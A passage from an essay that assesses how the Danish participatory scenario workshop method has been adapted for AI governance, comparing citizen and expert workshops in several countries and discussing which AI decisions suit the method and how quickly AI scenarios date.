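These reviews depend on what people have chosen to write up. Andersen and colleagues started with 198 articles published between 2003 and 2016 and kept the 30 that described European projects, their participants and their methods well enough to use. They complain that many projects barely appear in academic journals, and that organisers often keep results confidential or publish few details of their methods. The projects that do appear are probably better run than average, because failed workshops are unlikely to be written up.

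### What a questionnaire can show

Most claims that participatory scenarios work rest at least partly on what participants said afterwards. Organisers should believe participants if nearly all of them say a workshop was a waste of time. When nearly all say they learned something, that is decent evidence that they valued the event, some evidence that they learned, and much weaker evidence that the scenario method caused the learning.

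To see why, suppose that 18 of 20 participants say they understand their neighbours' views better after a scenario workshop. Suppose also that a similar town holds an ordinary public meeting of the same length, with the same facilitator and the same lunch, and that 16 of 20 people there give the same answer. Most of the benefit then came from spending time together, and very little from the scenarios. An evaluator who surveyed only the workshop participants couldn't know this.

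The Danish evaluation took place soon after the project, when participants couldn't yet know whether the better dialogue they expected would happen, so its finding on dialogue was partly a forecast. People who have just given up two days also have some reason to think the time was well spent, and they may want to be kind to the organisers.

Surveying more participants from each workshop would not remove these problems. Participants in one workshop have the same facilitator, scenarios and perhaps experts, so their answers aren't independent. If twenty-five of them are satisfied, that is closer to one piece of evidence that the method works than to twenty-five.

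A fair trial would compare several towns that held scenario workshops with several that discussed the same problem in another way, ideally with the method assigned by lottery. Researchers would ask factual questions before and after the discussions, and return a year or two later. This would be expensive, and few councils would let a lottery decide how they consult their residents.

An evaluator could check more cheaply whether a workshop led to action by using its action plan, which names who is responsible for each proposal. A year after the workshop, the evaluator could phone each of these people and ask what they had done and whether they would have done it without the workshop.

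## How have participatory scenarios been used for AI?

Searches in English, Danish and Italian found no AI workshop that used the full Danish format, with prepared scenarios, all four role groups and an action plan that assigns tasks. One may still exist, since organisers often publish little about their workshops. There are many looser variants, most with one or two of these parts.

Events called "scenario workshops" do not all use the same parts of the Danish method. In May 2026, the Berlin research cluster SCRIPTS and a science-fiction bookshop held one for 17 people, including a retired IT specialist and a company's head of AI. According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), three groups had two and a half hours to write a dystopia, a utopia and a scenario in between. The utopia was perhaps the hardest to write, and its group had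 monopolies broken up and a basic income introduced before describing the pleasant parts of that future. The participants presented and discussed their stories but did not plan any action.

### Prepared stories for citizens to judge

The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) describes an event closer to the Danish scenario workshop. The Board invited 26 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in public services, and its staff wrote three stories about services that don't yet exist: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and a system for predicting which young people need help. Participants discussed the stories in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and filled in a survey.

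The citizens were broadly positive about AI and gave the authorities eight pieces of advice. Some of the advice was predictable, such as protecting people's data. Other items could change what an authority does next: start where the consequences are small, be cautious with predictive analytics, and use the resources that AI frees to improve services. A finance department that had planned to keep the savings might object to the last of these, but no officials took part in the workshop to respond. Each story also concerned a different service, whereas the four Danish scenarios were alternative solutions to the same problem.

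In *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags describe a much larger exercise, which they presented at the CHI 2025 conference on human-computer interaction. Between July and December 2024, 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia attended one-day dialogues about generative AI or facial processing, which includes face recognition. They received reading material one to two weeks beforehand and tried the technology on the day.

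Each group then chose one of three prepared topics and a "what if" question, such as what would happen if facial processing became an established policing tool. The group mapped the direct and indirect consequences, voted on which mattered most and judged how likely they were. It finished with backcasting, describing a desirable future and working back to the measures that would lead there. This step resembles the Danish realisation phase, but the organisers mixed the groups by gender, age and knowledge of AI, not by role, so a group could propose a law without a legislator there to discuss it.

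Afterwards, 96–100 per cent of those who had discussed generative AI, and 75–100 per cent of those who had discussed facial processing, said the technology could be part of a desirable future. The question allowed them to assume that it would meet certain requirements and that suitable safeguards would exist, so even a strong critic of police face recognition might have agreed. Other results are more informative. Over 90 per cent in each group wanted legally binding rules, and participants in India and Germany were more critical of facial processing than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. But people had signed up for the dialogues, so the results don't measure national opinion.

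Democracy X, the successor to the Danish Board of Technology, is holding citizen labs on an AI assistant for digital public services. *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant* gives the dates as February to December 2026 and names CAISA, a Danish university cluster, as partner. Democracy X is asking citizens about their hopes and concerns, and about the values that should guide the assistant's development. There are no results yet. The project description treats the assistant as a given, so citizens can presumably influence how it works but not whether it exists. The description mentions neither scenarios nor role groups, which suggests that even the institution that invented the scenario workshop has chosen a simpler method for AI.

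### Futures that participants made themselves

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in the European Union, held two workshops in 2024 while preparing an opinion on AI at work. According to its *Outcome of Foresight workshops*, the first, on 27 June, produced four scenarios, and the second, on 26 September, produced an "ideal vision" for 2035. This sequence, from contrasting futures to a preferred one, resembles that of the Danish method. The Committee also had a definite use for the results, in the opinion it was preparing. However, it doesn't say who attended, so outsiders can't judge whether workers and employers had equal weight.

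The four scenarios in the European Economic and Social Committee's *The future of AI in the world of work and at the workplace* vary in geopolitical tension and social acceptance of AI. In "AI for us", both are high. Workers help to design the AI they use and work shorter hours for the same income, but society is partly militarised and under heavy surveillance. In "AI in spite of us", geopolitical tension is low but most people distrust AI, and some who refuse to work with it live in cooperative communities on the margins of society. Either scenario could prompt a good debate, but "AI for the few" seems harder to defend because it combines mistrust, unemployment and worsening working conditions.

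A trade union or an employer can't simply choose the outcome on either axis, although both can influence acceptance. Scenarios for AI could also use choices as axes. *Scenarie A Gennemsigtighedens Tidsalder*, an undated booklet for a Danish event, describes one of four futures for 2040 that differ in how strictly the state regulates AI and how well the population understands it. In this scenario, a scandal over stolen health data in 2028 leads to strict rules and a new party, the Technocrats, and by 2038 Danish firms are falling behind. Participants end the day by voting on which dilemmas to pass to politicians, who are left to find the answers.

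In the United Kingdom, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues started with the public and brought in officials later (*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, 2026). Eight people attended the first workshop and six the second, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. They completed stories about waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful, and built models of agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. They produced 14 artefacts, each with its own story.

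A third workshop was attended by 43 people from government, industry, research and charities. They placed the artefacts on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judged whether each would work, and listed what government and industry would have to provide. But every workshop had new participants, so the people who had invented an agent weren't there to explain it when an expert called it unworkable. Schneiders and colleagues regret this and suggest keeping the same people throughout, as the Danish project of 1992 did.

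*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about how far developers should make AI models, data and software open to others. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them from universities and about 9 per cent from government. After a day of talks, groups of seven to nine imagined the world they wanted in ten years, planned actions to bring it about, and drew up a list of research questions.

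The organisers did not seek consensus because they thought it tends to suppress minority views. Participants still agreed when discussing a future of shared prosperity, but they diverged when they had to propose actions. One group wrote that openness was "compulsory" but also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. Elsewhere, the proposals included both a legal safe harbour for open developers and holding developers liable for foreseeable harm.

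Recording these contradictions is useful because a vote would have hidden some of them. But Smith and colleagues found them mainly by comparing proposals during their analysis. Participants rarely disagreed explicitly at the event, so they didn't have to work out when a model should be closed or who would decide, which is what a legislator would most need to know. Most of the published actions also don't name anyone to carry them out.

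| Project | Who took part | Who wrote the scenarios | What followed | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Board of Technology | 26 citizens | The Board | Eight pieces of advice | Public authorities |
| Ullstein and colleagues | 284 citizens | Researchers set the topics, citizens developed them | Proposed measures | Policymakers in general |
| Democracy X | Citizens | None mentioned | Values and principles (planned) | Those developing the Danish assistant |
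| European Economic and Social Committee | Not listed | Participants | An ideal vision | The Committee itself |
| Schneiders and colleagues | 14 members of the public, then 43 stakeholders | The public | Judgements of feasibility | AI designers |
| Smith and colleagues | 75 registered, mostly academics | Participants | Actions and research questions | Policymakers and researchers |

### How much say do participants usually have?

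These projects are more participatory than much of the research on computing. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the decade to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. AI was the main subject of 21, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The review sorts the papers by how much power participants had:

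| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing, since the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios | 3 |
| **Consult** | Rank options or give feedback | 21 |
| **Include** | Change what the researchers had made | 13 |
| **Collaborate** | Help to create the scenarios, with less power than the researchers | 17 |
| **Own** | Design the process as equal partners or better | 5 |

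People helped to create the scenarios as collaborators or owners in 22 of the 59 papers (37 per cent). Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers in the "consult" group. Barnett and colleagues also found that papers with the most common aim, learning what stakeholders need and value, tended to use consultation, the weakest form of participation. The counts by level cover all of computing, not just AI, and come from a single digital library, so they leave out public bodies' own reports, like the Norwegian one. They also measure participants' power over the research, so a paper can score highly even if no council or company ever reads the scenarios.

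Some studies involve no meeting. *Anticipating impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) analysed stories about generative AI and the news that 119 EU residents wrote separately in an online survey. The writers included news consumers, technology developers and people who produce content. Collecting many different worries this way costs little, but participants can't respond to each other, as a developer might if a journalist blamed developers for a problem.

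Other projects involve plenty of discussion, but only among experts. For example, *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) used scenario building and backcasting with 21 experts to explore innovation and work in Europe up to 2045.

### Which decisions about AI suit the method?

Andersen and Jæger wrote their conditions for a suitable topic with towns and libraries in mind, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. But they fit some AI decisions very well, such as whether a hospital should use AI to decide which patients get scans first. The hospital needs to decide which tasks to automate, who checks the results and what happens to any time saved, and these choices are open until it signs a contract. Patients know what it is like to wait, nurses know which referrals tend to go wrong, and managers know what the hospital can afford.

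The organisers could also copy the Danish practice of making every scenario meet the same target. For example, the wait for a scan might fall to two weeks in all four. In the first, AI ranks the patients, and in the second, doctors rank them with advice from AI. In the third, the hospital opens in the evenings, and in the fourth, it shares scanners with neighbouring hospitals. Participants could then discuss what they would give up for a shorter wait.

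*Kunstig intelligens i en kommunal kontekst med fokus på tillid og troværdighed* (Knudsen, Svendsen and Olsen, 2024) sets out a plan for scenarios of AI in Danish local government in 2030. Researchers, municipal staff and politicians would write the scenarios in three workshops, and the organisers would then take them to citizens for discussion. Knudsen works for the municipality of Odense, where politicians have decided that digitalisation must free up the equivalent of 350 full-time jobs by 2030. That would give the scenario writers a target, though participants might well dispute it.

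Even a town controls only some of the decisions about the AI it uses. Knudsen and colleagues worry that Silicon Valley firms develop AI to make money and be first, while Danish municipalities use it to run a welfare state. Odense can refuse a product, limit its use or require a person to check its output, but it probably can't get a developer to retrain the underlying model. A local workshop should therefore concentrate on whether and how to use AI.

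Decisions about developing the most advanced models fit the conditions much worse. A few companies make these decisions, and governments can intervene, but the residents of a town have almost no influence. There is also little agreement on what needs doing. Some people want development to stop, others want it to go faster, and others think the dangers are exaggerated. Participants would have no agreed target like the Danish environmental goals for 2010, because nobody has settled how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable.

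Without a target, the scenarios are hard to write. If slow development ends well and fast development ends in disaster, the writer has more or less decided the debate. If all four scenarios end well, the writer has removed the main reason for having it. Participants could reject the endings, but they would then be arguing about a forecast, which a scenario workshop is supposed to avoid.

The results of a scenario workshop could go to a body more powerful than a town council. Andersen and Jæger allow for a national or international "customer", and AI has such customers. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) describes a citizens' panel held during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, whose messages went to political decision-makers and companies. In 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, asked for advice on AI in science, and the Commission's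 Scientific Advice Mechanism brought together 27 scientists and other experts to imagine science with AI in 2035. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* gives British policymakers five prepared scenarios that cover the most advanced models.

A developer can also be the customer. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 online workshops in early 2024 where nine mental-health experts drafted and voted on rules for how OpenAI's models should answer people with mental-health questions. The "scenarios" were example questions from users rather than pictures of the future, and no ordinary users took part. OpenAI and its research partners also set the agenda. Still, the topic was narrow, the experts had relevant experience, and the company had asked for the rules. A scenario workshop that included patients and addressed a similarly narrow question would meet most of the Danish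 conditions.

The reply is therefore right that participants can have influence beyond their own town. But it doesn't supply an agreed target for the larger question of whether to build more powerful models, and a company that accepts advice on mental health may not accept advice on that question. By the Danish Board's reasoning, a consensus conference would suit it better.

### Does fast progress make scenarios stale?

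The Danish scenarios of 1992 looked 18 years ahead, and their technology was modest enough that a programmable tap was still a sensible idea in 2010. AI changes much faster, and a rough test of how quickly AI scenarios date is to reread the European Economic and Social Committee's 2024 scenarios at the end of 2026, nine years before the date they describe. Three passages about what AI can do are already out of date.

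In "Artificial Intelligence for all", most people in 2035 have a personal AI assistant for work and private life. Such an assistant now sounds like an ordinary product, and Denmark is already consulting citizens about one for its public services. In "AI for us", AI takes over routine tasks and leaves people with complex work that requires judgement. But Feng and colleagues report that everyday users are rapidly taking up language models in law and mental health, where much of the work is not routine.

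"AI in spite of us" treats jobs that need empathy or discernment as hard to automate. The political scientist Genia Kostka, speaking at the SCRIPTS event, cited research in which a third of users described chatbots as "friends". People evidently accept more from machines than the scenario allows for, although this doesn't show that a chatbot would be a good nurse.

Other parts are still relevant. Workers still have to negotiate over who gets the gains from AI, how closely employers may monitor them, and whether they have a say before a system is introduced. Better models make these questions more urgent without changing them much. The problem is that all four scenarios vary politics and public opinion, but none treats AI's capability as a major uncertainty. GO-Science lists the future capability, ownership and safety of the most advanced models among the main unknowns.

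An out-of-date scenario can lead participants who believe it to make bad plans. A group that read "AI for us" might plan to retrain office workers for complex tasks, only to find that AI could do many of those too. Participants who follow the news might spot the mistake, but they would then spend the criticism phase correcting the scenario's claims about the technology instead of discussing the way of life it describes.

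A nearer date helps a little. Knudsen and colleagues chose 2030, partly because it fits municipal budgets and four-year council terms. They also cite a rule of thumb that, because change is accelerating, people should look back two to four times as far as they look ahead. To think six years ahead about AI in local government, they looked back to 2000, when Danish citizens didn't yet deal with the state online.

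Organisers could also rewrite the scenarios shortly before the meeting. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models can produce and revise scenarios in large numbers, though only two of the 59 papers they reviewed had used them for this. In Sweden, Persson, Amann and colleagues designed and tested a workshop where participants create scenarios with generative AI (*Co-Creating the Future with AI*). Late rewriting could keep the technology in the scenarios up to date, but it leaves little time for the repeated outside criticism that the Danish scenarios went through.
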